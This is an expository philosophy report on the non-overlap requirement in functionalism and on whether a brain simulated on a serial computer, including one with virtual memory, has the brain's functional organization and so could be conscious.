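# The non-overlap requirement and the consciousness of brains simulated on serial computers

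## What functionalism says about simulated brains

The non-overlap requirement is a proposed condition on which physical systems can have the organization of a mind. Each distinct part of that organization must have its own piece of matter, which it shares with no other part. Philosophers who have proposed versions of this requirement word it differently and have no common name for it. Its hardest case is a brain simulated on a serial computer, in which one processor carries out instructions one after another on data held in memory. Many functionalists think that a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious, but the requirement seems to imply that they are wrong.

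### Roles and the things that play them

Functionalism is the view that what makes a state a pain, a belief or a desire is the role it plays in a larger system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a deliberately simple account of pain as an example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the pain to stop, and it causes wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. On this account, any creature in an internal state that plays this role is in pain. The activity of certain nerve fibres might play the role in humans, and a state of some silicon organ might play it in a Martian. The physical thing or state that plays a role is its *realizer*. Philosophers call the possibility of different realizers in different creatures *multiple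 realizability*.

Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" and not a physical-chemical state of the brain. The course notes *Putnam on identity theory* reproduce his best-known argument, which needs only one example. If a psychological predicate such as "is in pain" clearly applies to both a mammal and an octopus, but the physical-chemical state behind it differs in the two animals, then the theory that mental states are physical-chemical states of the brain is false.

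In *What Is Functionalism*, Ned Block illustrates the idea with a machine that has two states, S1 and S2. When the machine receives a "1" in S1, it emits "Odd" and goes into S2. When it receives a "1" in S2, it emits "Even" and goes back into S1. S1 is defined entirely by these relations to inputs, outputs and the other state. An electrical relay could be this machine, and so could a clerk who turns over a coin at each "1" and calls out the word. For the clerk, S1 would be the state in which the coin is heads up. Functionalists think of pain in the same way, but with a far longer list of relations.

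Consciousness is a harder case than belief, because an experience has a particular feel and it is not obvious that any list of relations captures it. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that in the actual world, natural laws guarantee that a system with the right organization has experiences. Other functionalists make the stronger claim that experience is nothing over and above the organization. Both views imply that a simulated brain with the right organization is conscious, so the difference between them hardly matters here.

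### Replacing one neuron

Block's machine has no parts to speak of. It is in one state or the other as a whole, and a system like that gives the non-overlap requirement nothing to apply to. A brain has parts, and a *functional organization*, in the sense that matters here, is a pattern among parts. Chalmers specifies one by giving a number of components, the possible states of each component, and the dependencies among them: how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those previous states. In symbols, let sᵢ(t) be the state of component i at step t, and x(t) the input at that step. The organization is then a list of functions, one for each of the n components,

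sᵢ(t+1) = Fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)),

with further functions for the outputs. What the components are made of appears nowhere in the list.

A physical system realizes, or *implements*, such an organization when we can divide the system into components, and group the physical states of those components, so that the causal dependencies among them match the functions. Philosophers disagree about what else implementation requires.

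Chalmers has his readers imagine a single neuron in a living brain giving way to a silicon chip. Tiny transducers on the chip take in electrical signals and chemical ions and turn them into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. If the chip responds to every possible input as the neuron would have responded, then Fᵢ for that component is what it was before, and so is every other function on the list. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals at the same times. One realizer has changed and the organization has not. (Chalmers goes on to replace the remaining neurons too, as an argument about consciousness, but a single replacement is enough to fix the meaning of the word "organization".)

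The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* doubts whether anyone could build a chip that replaces a neuron. Neurons exchange chemicals as well as electrical pulses, so the chip would need detectors for each kind of neurotransmitter at every point of its surface, along with a stock of material to make new ones. Its designer might find that only a neuron can do everything a neuron does. This is a reasonable worry about a chip that has to work among living cells. It has less force against a simulation of the whole brain, where the neighbouring neurons are also simulated and no real molecules need to be exchanged, although the simulation would still have to compute all that chemistry.

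### Behaviour, psychology and neurons

The sentence "The right functional organization is enough for consciousness" is ambiguous, so people who agree with it may be accepting claims of very different strength.

On the boldest view, anything disposed to act as a conscious person acts, in every circumstance, is conscious. Functionalism developed partly in reaction to this view. A skilled actor can become reliably disposed to produce pain behaviour without feeling any pain. Block's Blockhead is a more extreme counterexample, which Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* retells with spreadsheets. A computer replaces the brain and controls a human body by radio. At each moment it converts the signals from the sense organs into a string of characters and finds that string in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the instruction for the muscles, and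 the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The entries make the body behave, in every possible circumstance, exactly as it would have with its own brain.

Mainstream functionalism, as Pelczar calls the widely held view that the detailed processing among a brain's neurons matters, implies that Blockhead has no mind, because nothing in the workbook corresponds to the signals between neurons. Pelczar disagrees, and defends a view similar to the behavioural claim. On his view, a system's mental life depends only on how the states of its output surface (in a brain, the motor neurons) depend on earlier states of its input surface, whatever lies in between.

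A less sweeping claim is that coarse psychological organization is enough. The parts here are things like perceptual systems, memories and desires, and a theory of this kind need not mention cells. One candidate is global workspace theory. As Derek Shiller (2023) describes it in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, the mind consists of fairly modular systems that share information through a central repository, and conscious experiences are the blocks of information held there and sent out to the modules. If that architecture suffices by itself, then a program could be conscious without resembling a brain cell by cell. Shiller adds that the theory could be true of human beings even if the architecture did not suffice on its own. Putnam's octopus bears on this claim as well, since an octopus's nervous system does not match a mammal's neuron for neuron. *Computational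 functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* makes the natural objection that the example shows at most that octopus pain and human pain play similar roles, which leaves open whether they feel the same.

The most cautious claim is that neuron-level organization is enough for consciousness. Chalmers makes this precise with his principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, "at a fine enough grain", will have qualitatively identical experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise, Chalmers's sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization without sharing his experiences. A grain is fine enough if it settles how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks that the level of neurons probably meets that standard in the brain and that a coarser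 level might too.

Someone who believes that simulations can be conscious needs only the cautious claim. In this report, *simulation-based functionalism* is the view that a running simulation is conscious if it preserves a conscious brain's functional organization in enough detail. A person can hold this view while denying that Blockhead has a mind, and without having any opinion about global workspaces or octopuses. The view also has a weaker form than Chalmers's principle would support, in which the simulation has some experience, though perhaps not the original brain's.

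The non-overlap requirement is a problem for the many philosophers who think consciousness depends on what happens inside a system but not on what the system is made of. If the right behaviour is enough for consciousness, it does not matter what a computer's virtual neurons share. Philosophers such as Block, who think that the electrochemical signalling of real brains may be essential, already doubt that the simulation is conscious.

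### What it takes to simulate a brain

A neuron-level simulation needs a stored state for each neuron and a rule for updating it. The state may be one number or many, depending on how much of the cell's condition affects what it does next. At each step, the program applies the rule to the old states and current inputs, then stores the new states. A *virtual neuron* is a neuron that exists as data in a running simulation. If other brain cells turn out to have a role of their own, the simulation needs to store their states too.

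Real neurons vary continuously, while a digital computer stores values with finite precision. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, does not think this matters. Brains are noisy, so it is implausible that a mind's proper working depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity. A discrete simulation may not do exactly what a given brain does on a particular occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done had the noise been slightly different.

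Under functionalism, a system must do more than go through the right sequence of states once, because a recording can do that. Suppose neuron C fires at a given step if and only if neurons A and B both fired at the previous step. During one session, A and B always happen to fire together, and a film of the session, with a light for each neuron, shows C firing one step after them each time. If we black out B's light in a frame where it was on, C's light still comes on in the next frame, because that frame was fixed when the film was shot. If we change B's stored value at the same point in a simulation, C does not fire, because the program computes C's new state from the current states of A and B. The film shows the state of every neuron at every step, but none of the lights in it depends on any other.

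Chalmers builds this difference into the definition of implementation. For every transition in the formal description, it must be true that if the system *were* in the first state, it *would* go into the second, even if the first state never occurs. He uses this condition to answer the triviality problem, the objection that under loose rules for implementation almost any object implements almost any computation, but it also separates simulations from recordings. A system with 1,000 parts and ten possible states for each part has 10^1000 overall states, and a simulation must have the right successor for each one, whereas an hour of film at a thousand frames a second contains only 3.6 million frames. The condition also covers inputs, so a simulated brain must be such that it would have responded correctly to something nobody actually said. Blockhead meets this requirement for inputs but lacks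 a state for each neuron.

Chalmers argues that whether a simulation has a property of the thing it simulates depends on the property. He is answering the common objection that a computer model of a mind is no more a mind than a model of a hurricane is a hurricane. Being a hurricane partly involves wind and air, which no pattern of dependencies in a computer supplies. If consciousness depends on the pattern alone, however, then whatever has the pattern is conscious. This argument applies to the running machine, in which voltages affect one another, and not to the text of the program. It also assumes that the pattern is enough, so it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks the brain's chemistry matters in its own right.

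Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organizational invariance is a conditional claim. If a system has the same organization as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. The principle doesn't specify which systems have that organization, and it would be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and the like to have it. Simulation-based functionalism therefore needs a second premise, that a computer running the simulation has the brain's organization rather than merely calculating what something with that organization would do.

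The non-overlap requirement threatens this second premise. In a brain, each neuron is a separate cell that changes state through its own activity. In a serial computer, one processor updates every virtual neuron in turn. As Shiller describes it, a neuron's data sits in memory until the processor loads it, alters it and stores it again. The virtual neurons may also share memory. Every dependency in the list of functions may therefore hold, for all possible states and inputs, even if no part of the machine can be identified as one neuron rather than another. Yet Chalmers, in the same paper that defends conscious simulations, calls it "a natural requirement" that each element of the organization correspond to a distinct physical region, though he allows that there may be alternatives. Shiller considers a similar constraint, on which any single bit of material may help determine the state of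 at most one part. If implementation requires separate parts in this sense, a perfectly faithful simulation of a conscious brain might still lack the brain's organization, and a functionalist could not cite that organization as a reason to call the simulation conscious.

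## Why a mind's functional parts might have to be physically separate

The idea that a mind's parts need separate matter grew out of the triviality problem. Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism but later turned against it, claimed to prove in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realizes every abstract finite automaton. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind. Chalmers defends computation against this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), partly by requiring that the parts of a computation occupy distinct physical regions.

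### Putnam's rock

A finite-state automaton is a machine like Block's, with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam starts with automata that have no inputs, so each state has exactly one successor. His example alternates between two states, A and B. He picks the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, in which the automaton has to go through the sequence ABABABA.

Putnam argues that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep altering it. The states it passes through in one minute therefore all differ from those of any other minute. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. Define *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then alternates between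 *a* and *b* each minute, starting with *a*, so if we pair *a* with A and *b* with B, it goes through ABABABA. The construction uses no special fact about rocks or this automaton, so it works for any object that is never in the same total state twice and any automaton without inputs.

Chalmers's objection is about what the rock would have done in other circumstances. As with the film of the firing neurons, it isn't enough for the right states to follow one another once. He doesn't argue that *a* and *b* are arbitrary bundles of physical conditions rather than real states of the rock, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

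The rock fails this test in two ways. First, the transitions that do occur are accidents of the surroundings. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a physical state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Second, an automaton usually has transitions that don't come up in a given run. Suppose the automaton also has a rule that state C leads to state D, but a run that starts in A never reaches C. Putnam's construction pairs no state of the rock with C, so nothing makes it true that the rock would have gone into D if it had been in C. At most, the rock reproduces a trace of the automaton, meaning the sequence of states in one run.

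### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own objection doesn't apply to a rock that contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any subsystem that reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial has many possible positions and stays in whichever one it starts in. Neither is hard to find, since radioactive decay might supply a clock and marks on the rock could serve as a dial.

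Suppose an automaton's states A and B lead to each other, as do C and D. The dial happens to be at position 1. We assign the automaton's states to combinations of clock and dial as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The system moves along the top row. If the dial had been at position 2, the system would have moved along the bottom row, so it is now true that it would have gone into D if it had been in C. An automaton with more states just needs more dial positions. The clock makes every transition reliable, and the dial takes care of the transitions that never happen. Chalmers concludes that every physical system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. (The clock needs an endless series of states so that the table never runs out of columns, but he thinks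 that most continuous systems probably contain one.)

This is nearly as bad as Putnam's original result. Chalmers thinks the problem is that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only go through a fixed sequence of states. A person's life, though, could have gone differently at every point if something different had happened to them.

Adding inputs makes an automaton harder to implement, because a clock and a dial don't respond to them. But if the system also records every input it receives, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can assign those physical states to the automaton's internal states however we need to. Any system with a dial and such a record therefore implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers compares a machine that simply outputs zero with one that checks whether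 its input is a prime number and then outputs zero whatever the answer. If we add a dial and an input record to the first machine, it implements the second as well.

If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, then any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances have the same mental life, provided that each carries a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then add only the camera and the dial to the behavioural view it was supposed to improve on. A functionalist who wants to deny that Blockhead has a mind can't accept this.

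### Automata with parts

In all these cases the automaton's state is an undivided label, so a mapping can attach it to any assortment of physical states. Chalmers therefore introduces the *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA, whose state is a vector [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each element has finitely many possible values, called substates. The functions F₁ to Fₙ that described a brain's organization together form the transition rule of a CSA with one element for each neuron.

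To implement a CSA, a physical system must have internal states that we can decompose into substates [s¹, s², …, sⁿ], each of which maps onto a substate of the corresponding element. Inputs and outputs need similar mappings. Then, for every transition in the automaton's rule,

([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ]),

it must be true that if the system's internal state and input map onto the left-hand side, this causes it to enter a state and produce an output that map onto the right-hand side. As before, the condition applies to transitions that never occur.

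Chalmers limits what counts as a decomposition by requiring each element of the vector to correspond to an independent element of the physical system. He then stipulates that each one "corresponds to a distinct physical region in the system, although there are other alternatives". This is the closest there is to a standard statement of the non-overlap requirement. It is a modest one, because he is choosing a workable meaning for "independent" rather than claiming to have discovered that minds need separate parts.

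He does argue that some condition of this kind is necessary, and a small example shows how the argument works. Suppose a CSA has two elements, A and B, each with the value 0 or 1, and at every step each takes the other's previous value. Now imagine a device with one pointer and four positions. The pointer moves from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 2, and it stays where it is at 1 and 4. Say that A is 1 when the pointer is at 3 or 4, that B is 1 when the pointer is at 2 or 4, and that each is 0 otherwise. The device then reproduces every transition of the CSA. For instance, when the pointer is at 2, A is 0 and B is 1, and one step later the pointer is at 3 and the values have swapped. But no influence passes between A and B, because the device contains only a pointer.

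The same method works for any CSA. We replace each vector with a single label, which gives an ordinary finite-state automaton, and find a system that implements it. Then we count element i as having value v whenever the system is in a physical state whose label stands for a vector with v in the i-th place. As Chalmers puts it, the conditions for implementing a CSA would "collapse" into the conditions for implementing the simpler automaton. The triviality problem would then return in full, because a clock and a dial implement every simple automaton without inputs and so would also implement every CSA without inputs, including one with billions of interacting elements.

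Distinct regions block the manoeuvre, because the pointer can't be in two places at once. If A and B have separate regions, every possible state of A's region must produce the right result with every possible state of B's. With n elements and k values each, there are kⁿ combinations, and very few physical systems will handle all of them correctly by luck.

The argument, though, supports only some condition of independence. Chalmers calls separate regions "the easiest way" to provide it and allows that a weaker condition might be enough. That condition would have to require more than that the elements can take their values in any combination, since A and B can do that in the pointer device too.

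### The Number Mapper

Shiller reaches a similar condition by imagining a computer called the Number Mapper. Its processor has three registers, each holding one number. The first number encodes everything a person is perceiving, the second the total state of a human brain, and the third the person's behaviour. An enormous table in the machine's memory lists the brain state and behaviour that would follow, in a normal human, from every combination of brain state and perception. On each cycle the machine looks up the numbers in its first two registers and writes the results into the second and third.

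The numbering of brain states is arbitrary. Suppose a certain neuron is firing in the brain states numbered 12, 5,031, 88,764 and many others. We can then say that the machine has that neuron firing whenever its second register holds one of those numbers. If we do this for every neuron, the machine satisfies every function on the brain's list, and it would also have satisfied them for perceptions and brain states that never occur. So the Number Mapper, unlike Blockhead, has a state for each neuron, if this way of finding them is legitimate.

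Nobody could build the Number Mapper. A brain of only 300 neurons, each either firing or not, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Shiller uses the machine to test intuitions about implementation. He thinks it plausible that the machine would not be conscious, and he looks for something that a brain has and the machine lacks.

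One candidate is separateness, his rule that any bit of material may help determine the state of at most one part. The Number Mapper violates this rule because the single number in its second register determines the state of every neuron.

However, Shiller includes separateness in a survey of possible constraints that he says he is not trying to assess, and he warns that it may be too powerful. We don't yet know how to divide the human brain into the parts that matter for consciousness. If those parts turn out to overlap, separateness would imply that human beings are not conscious. He considers this a reason for caution, but not a decisive reason to reject the constraint.

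The Number Mapper is also weaker evidence for separateness than it looks, because it has more than one odd feature. Shiller notes that it would also break a rule against gerrymandered states. A reader who feels sure the machine has no experiences might be reacting to the arbitrary code or the giant table rather than to the shared register.

We can test this by changing the code. Suppose the second register has one binary digit for each neuron, 1 when the neuron is firing and 0 when it isn't. The register still holds a single long number, and the machine still looks up its successor in a table. But each neuron now has its own digit, so the overlap in the register is gone. Someone who thought the original machine was mindless will probably think the same of this one, since only the numbering is different. If so, their intuition was not about overlap in the register. The neurons do still share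 the table and the device that reads it.

### Three versions of the requirement

The requirement that distinct parts not share matter could be about the matter that holds the parts' states or the matter that changes those states. It could also apply at a moment or over a lifetime. Neither Chalmers nor Shiller puts the requirement in symbols, so the formulas here are a reconstruction.

Let R(i,t) be the material that fixes part i's state at time t. In a brain, this might be a particular cell. In the recoded Number Mapper, it is the piece of circuitry that holds one binary digit. The *state version* of the requirement is that, at any time t,

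R(i,t) ∩ R(j,t) = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

The original Number Mapper fails this, because R(i,t) is the whole register for every i. The recoded one passes.

A system can meet the state version even if its parts trade places. Two people who swap lockers every Monday never share a locker, but over a month each locker has held both people's belongings. The *over-time version* forbids this too. For all times t and t′,

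R(i,t) ∩ R(j,t′) = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

Setting t′ equal to t gives the state version, so whatever meets the over-time version also meets the state version. Taken literally, the over-time version may be too strict even for brains. The particles that make up a neuron change gradually, as Shiller mentions, and an atom that leaves one cell could end up in another. A defender would have to restrict the condition to fairly short periods or count a cell as the same piece of material even as its atoms are replaced.

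The *mechanism version* is about what produces a part's changes of state. Let M(i,t) be the machinery that carries out the function Fᵢ at time t, taking in the earlier states and inputs and producing part i's new state. The mechanism version requires M(i,t) to belong to part i, so that M(i,t) and M(j,t′) have nothing in common when i and j are different parts. Other parts can still influence the result. In a brain, neurons A and B influence neuron C, but C's own membrane combines the signals arriving at C. The recoded Number Mapper meets the over-time version, because each of its digits always stands for the same neuron, but it fails the mechanism version, because one table and one lookup device update all the digits.

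Chalmers's stipulation is best read as the over-time version. His definition doesn't mention time, but he gives virtual memory as an example of a system without "disjoint regions for each computational component". In virtual memory, a computer stores a value wherever it has free space and uses a pointer to find it again. Two such values can still be in different places at any given moment, so virtual memory would be a problem only if each element had to keep the same region permanently, which the state version doesn't require. Chalmers doesn't insist on the over-time version, though, since he thinks a more flexible condition might handle virtual memory.

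Chalmers does not seem to accept the mechanism version either. The same paper discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person carries out a computer program by hand. Although one person does all the updating, Chalmers thinks the marks on paper have a causal organization distinct from that of the person's brain. He could not hold this view if he thought every element needed its own machinery.

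Shiller's separateness fits the state version best. The phrase "at most one part" could mean at most one at a time or at most one ever, but he treats whether a part keeps the same material over time as a separate constraint, continuity. The mechanism version is close to another of his proposals, causal integration, which requires a part's own material to be active in producing the part's changes. If we also assume that no two parts share material, then no two parts share machinery. The mechanism version therefore combines ideas he considers separately, and he doesn't state it as a rule about overlap.

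Two other rules about minds and their parts sound similar to the non-overlap requirement. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam adds a condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be decomposed into parts that each have the kind of organization needed for pain. He wanted to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain. His condition rules out the swarm even though the bees share no matter, but not the Number Mapper, whose neurons share all their matter, because a single neuron lacks the organization needed for pain. The other rule comes from integrated information theory. In Shiller's summary of the theory, a system is conscious if its parts have an irreducible collective capacity to determine its future states or constrain its past ones. The rule is that two overlapping systems cannot both be conscious, so your brain and your brain minus one neuron are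 not two minds. This rule is for choosing between candidates for being a whole mind, whereas the non-overlap requirement applies to the parts inside one candidate.

### What separate regions fail to exclude

Even if every element has its own region, some systems that seem to compute nothing still qualify. In the first example, which Chalmers found himself, three regions each store a string of symbols. If the strings are *a*, *b* and *c* and the input is *I*, then at the next step all three regions store *abcI*. The regions never overlap, but each now contains a full record of what was in all three.

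Because each region holds a complete copy, the three previous substates and the input can be worked out from its string. This lets a mapping do all the computing while the system only copies. The mapping counts the first region's string as whatever substate F₁ gives for those previous substates and that input, and does the same for the second region with F₂ and the third with F₃. Every transition comes out right, including those from combinations of strings that never actually occur together, since the system would have copied those as well. This would not work if each region recorded only its own past, because an element's next state usually depends on the other elements.

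The strings at least triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. A CSA for a mind would have far more than three elements, and Chalmers calculates that the copying system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He is satisfied that no realistic system could have a mind's organization in this way. But he also thinks such systems shouldn't count as implementations at all, so his definition is incomplete. He suggests it might need a clause requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or one about causal relevance, and leaves the details for later work.

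A machine that the laws of nature rule out matters only to the stronger form of functionalism. It has no bearing on the weaker claim that the right organization gives rise to consciousness only because of those laws. But if consciousness is nothing more than the right organization, a definition of that organization that gives the wrong result for imaginary machines leaves out part of what consciousness is.

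Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives a much smaller counterexample. It uses a weighing scale and eight weights, from 1 gram to 128 grams, each twice as heavy as the one before. The reading shows exactly which weights are on the scale. A reading of 17 grams, for instance, can only mean the 16-gram and 1-gram weights. Each weight has its own spot, and we treat its presence as a 1 and its absence as a 0, so the arrangement represents a number in binary. We then mark each of the 256 possible readings "prime" or "not prime".

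The scale only adds weights, but under this mapping it tests whether numbers are prime. The digits of the input are in separate places, the output is somewhere else, and the answer would be right for every arrangement of the weights. Whoever marked the readings had already worked out which ones are prime. Mallah points out that we can also reverse what presence and absence mean for any weight. If we do this for the 16-gram and 1-gram weights, an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

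Mallah thinks that this problem, if unsolved, would make the notion of implementation trivial and so refute the view that minds are computations. That seems too strong, because a kitchen scale won't turn out to have the organization of a brain. The scale performs a single step and gives a one-digit answer. A second digit that depended on all the weights in some other way would need another pointer that recorded the same information, which would make the scale a small version of the copying system. Precision is also a problem, since a hundred weights would require a pointer with about 10³⁰ distinguishable positions.

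The example does show that false implementations don't have to be larger than the universe. It also suggests why putting substates in separate regions is not enough to make them independent. The pointer is in a different place from the weights, but everything about the weights can be inferred from its position, and everything about each copied string can be inferred from any of the others. Mallah therefore wants to define independence by how much the physical state behind one substate reveals about the others, and he keeps spatial non-overlap only as "a useful rule of thumb".

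## How a serial computer shares hardware among simulated neurons

In a serial computer, all the virtual neurons share one processor, which updates each of them. They might also share the memory that holds their states, either at the same time or one after another. The state, over-time and mechanism versions of the non-overlap requirement forbid different kinds of sharing, so which versions a simulation violates depends on where the computer stores each neuron's state and what changes it.

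### A network of three neurons

A network of three neurons is small enough to follow through every operation. (The example is new, not taken from the literature. So are the four ways of storing it described below, though two of them use methods found in ordinary operating systems.) Each of the neurons *a*, *b* and *c* is either on (1) or off (0). At each step,

a′ = not c,  b′ = a,  c′ = b,

where the prime marks the new value. Neuron *b* copies what *a* was doing one step earlier, *c* copies *b*, and *a* does the opposite of *c*. If we write the values in the order *abc* and start with every neuron off, the network goes through

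000 → 100 → 110 → 111 → 011 → 001 → 000

and then repeats. Two of the eight possible combinations never come up in this run. If the network were in 010 it would go to 101, and from 101 it would go back to 010. A simulation has to get these right too, because implementation depends on what would have happened as well as on what does happen.

Engineers can build this network directly as a Johnson counter, a ring of three small circuits called flip-flops. Each flip-flop holds one value and updates it at every clock tick, according to the signal from the flip-flop before it. Each neuron is then a separate piece of hardware that makes its own changes. The ring meets all three versions of the requirement if the clock and power supply don't count as part of the machinery. A defender of the mechanism version needs a similar allowance for brains, since neurons share a blood supply.

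### Layout 1: separate memory cells

Suppose we simulate the network on a computer with one processor and give each neuron a memory cell, a piece of circuitry that holds one binary digit. (Real processors handle at least eight digits at a time, but that makes no difference here.) The processor loads a copy of a value into a register, a small store inside the processor. It then computes with the copy and stores the result in memory. To update *a*, for example, it loads *c*, inverts it and stores the result in *a*'s cell.

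If the program does this for each neuron in turn, it computes the wrong next state. Starting from 000, it loads *c*, which is 0, and stores 1 in *a*'s cell. Next it loads *a* to work out *b*. But *a*'s cell already holds the new value, so *b* becomes 1, and then *c* becomes 1 for the same reason. The machine ends up in 111 instead of 100.

Changing the order doesn't help. If the program updates *c* first, then *b*, then *a*, it gets from 000 to 100 correctly, but it goes from 110 to 011 instead of 111, because it computes *a* from the new value of *c*. The neurons depend on one another in a ring, so whichever neuron the program updates first, it still needs that neuron's old value to update another.

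The program therefore has to keep the old values until it has finished with them. A simple way to do this is to give each neuron a second cell for its next value. One step from 000 then looks like this.

| Operation | Register afterwards | Current *abc* | Next *abc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | 000 | 000 |
| Load *c*, invert it, store it as next *a* | 1 | 000 | 100 |
| Load *a*, store it as next *b* | 0 | 000 | 100 |
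| Load *b*, store it as next *c* | 0 | 000 | 100 |
| Copy the next values into the current cells | 0 | 100 | 100 |

One step of the network takes many operations of the machine, so we have to read off the network's state at the right moments. In the step from 010 to 101, the current cells pass through 110 and 100 while the processor is copying, and the network should enter neither state. We can ignore these states by counting the step as complete only when the copying has finished. Chalmers allows choices of this sort. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) quotes a passage in which Chalmers asks whether a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape, makes one transition or two when it writes a symbol and then moves its head. Chalmers thinks the answer matters little.

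This layout meets the state version because each neuron's value depends on its own two cells. It also meets the over-time version because each cell belongs to the same neuron throughout.

The register is better regarded as part of the machinery that changes the neurons than as something that passes from one neuron to another, even though it holds a copy of *c* at one moment and a copy of *a* at the next. It doesn't determine what state any neuron is in. If we wiped it between steps, the next step would still be correct, but if we changed the digit in *c*'s cell, it would not.

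That machinery violates the mechanism version because M(a,t), M(b,t) and M(c,t) all include the same processor. In this small program, each neuron has its own instructions, since only *a* needs "load *c*, invert it, store it". A larger simulation would probably use the same instructions for every neuron, in a loop that reads each neuron's connections from a list in memory.

Such details can go in the instructions or in a list. This choice is familiar in computer science, which distinguishes *control*, which governs changes, from *data*, which undergo them. As Sprevak explains, a Turing machine can have a complicated head and simple marks on its tape, or a simple head and more of the control information on the tape. In a PC, changing the control might mean using a different processor, while changing the data might mean using different memory.

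Sprevak objects that Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton loses this distinction. If we describe a Turing machine as such an automaton, the head and the tape squares all become elements of one long vector, and nothing in the description requires them to be different kinds of component.

The vector for the three-neuron network contains *a*, *b* and *c* and doesn't include the processor. The functions specify how these values depend on one another, but not what carries out the changes. The description therefore fits the ring of flip-flops and the serial computer equally well. Anyone who thinks only the ring has the right organization must add the mechanism version as a further condition, because it doesn't follow from the functions.

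### Layout 2: reused memory

Most programs don't control which physical cells hold their data. The operating system gives each program *virtual memory*, a range of addresses that need not correspond to fixed places in the hardware. In Linux, every memory access normally uses a virtual address, which the processor translates into a physical one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*. The system divides physical memory into page frames and the program's addresses into pages of the same size. Page tables record which frame holds which page.

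To illustrate the translation, suppose each page has 100 cells, so that virtual address 207 means position 7 on page 2. If page 2 is in frame 9, the processor goes to physical address 907. If the system later moves the page to frame 4, the value moves to 407, but the program still uses address 207. Real systems use binary addresses. The processor uses the highest digits to look up the frame through several levels of tables, and the lowest digits give the position within the frame.

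Virtual memory lets programs use more memory than the machine has. When free frames run low, the system takes some back. If a frame holds data that exists nowhere else, the system writes the data to disk (*swapping out* the page) before reusing the frame. When the program needs the page again, the system loads it into an available frame, possibly a different one.

Suppose each of the three neurons has its own page, which holds just its current and next values. Only two frames are available for these pages, so one neuron's page is always on disk. To compute the next values, the machine might move the pages as follows.

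| Calculation | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Only on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| a′ = not c | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| b′ = a | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| c′ = b | *c* | *b* | *a* |

By the end, frame 1 has held both *a* and *c*, and frame 2 has held both *b* and *c*. This violates the over-time version but not the state version, because no cell ever holds the states of two neurons at once. For instance, the computer copies *b*'s page to disk before it loads *c*'s page into frame 2. This briefly puts *b* in two places, which the state version allows.

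Three simulated neurons would fit in any computer's memory, but a whole brain might not. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each one needed a page of 4,096 bytes, which is enough for four bytes of data on each of about a thousand connections, the simulation would take up about 350 terabytes. A machine with less memory would constantly have to reassign frames from one neuron to another.

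Data also moves when there is plenty of memory. Free frames tend to become scattered, and Linux sometimes gathers them into one block by moving occupied pages to the other end of a memory zone. Shiller adds that programs place their own data wherever there is room. When a program calls a function, it sets aside memory for the function's values, and the next call may use a different region. He therefore thinks that the activation levels in an artificial neural network, which play a role similar to the on/off values here, are likely to move even within a single run.

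This makes the physical condition for "*a* is on" rather long. Either *a*'s digit is 1 in frame 1, or it is 1 in frame 2, or it is 1 on the disk, and so on for every place *a* might be. Sprevak points out that we describe many states of ordinary PCs in this way, as one signal in one component or another signal somewhere else, and he sees nothing wrong with that in itself. Putnam's argument about the rock also used states made from a string of "or"s, but the rock differs physically from the computer because it has nothing equivalent to page tables. These direct the processor to wherever *a*'s digit currently is, and would do so whether the digit was 0 or 1.

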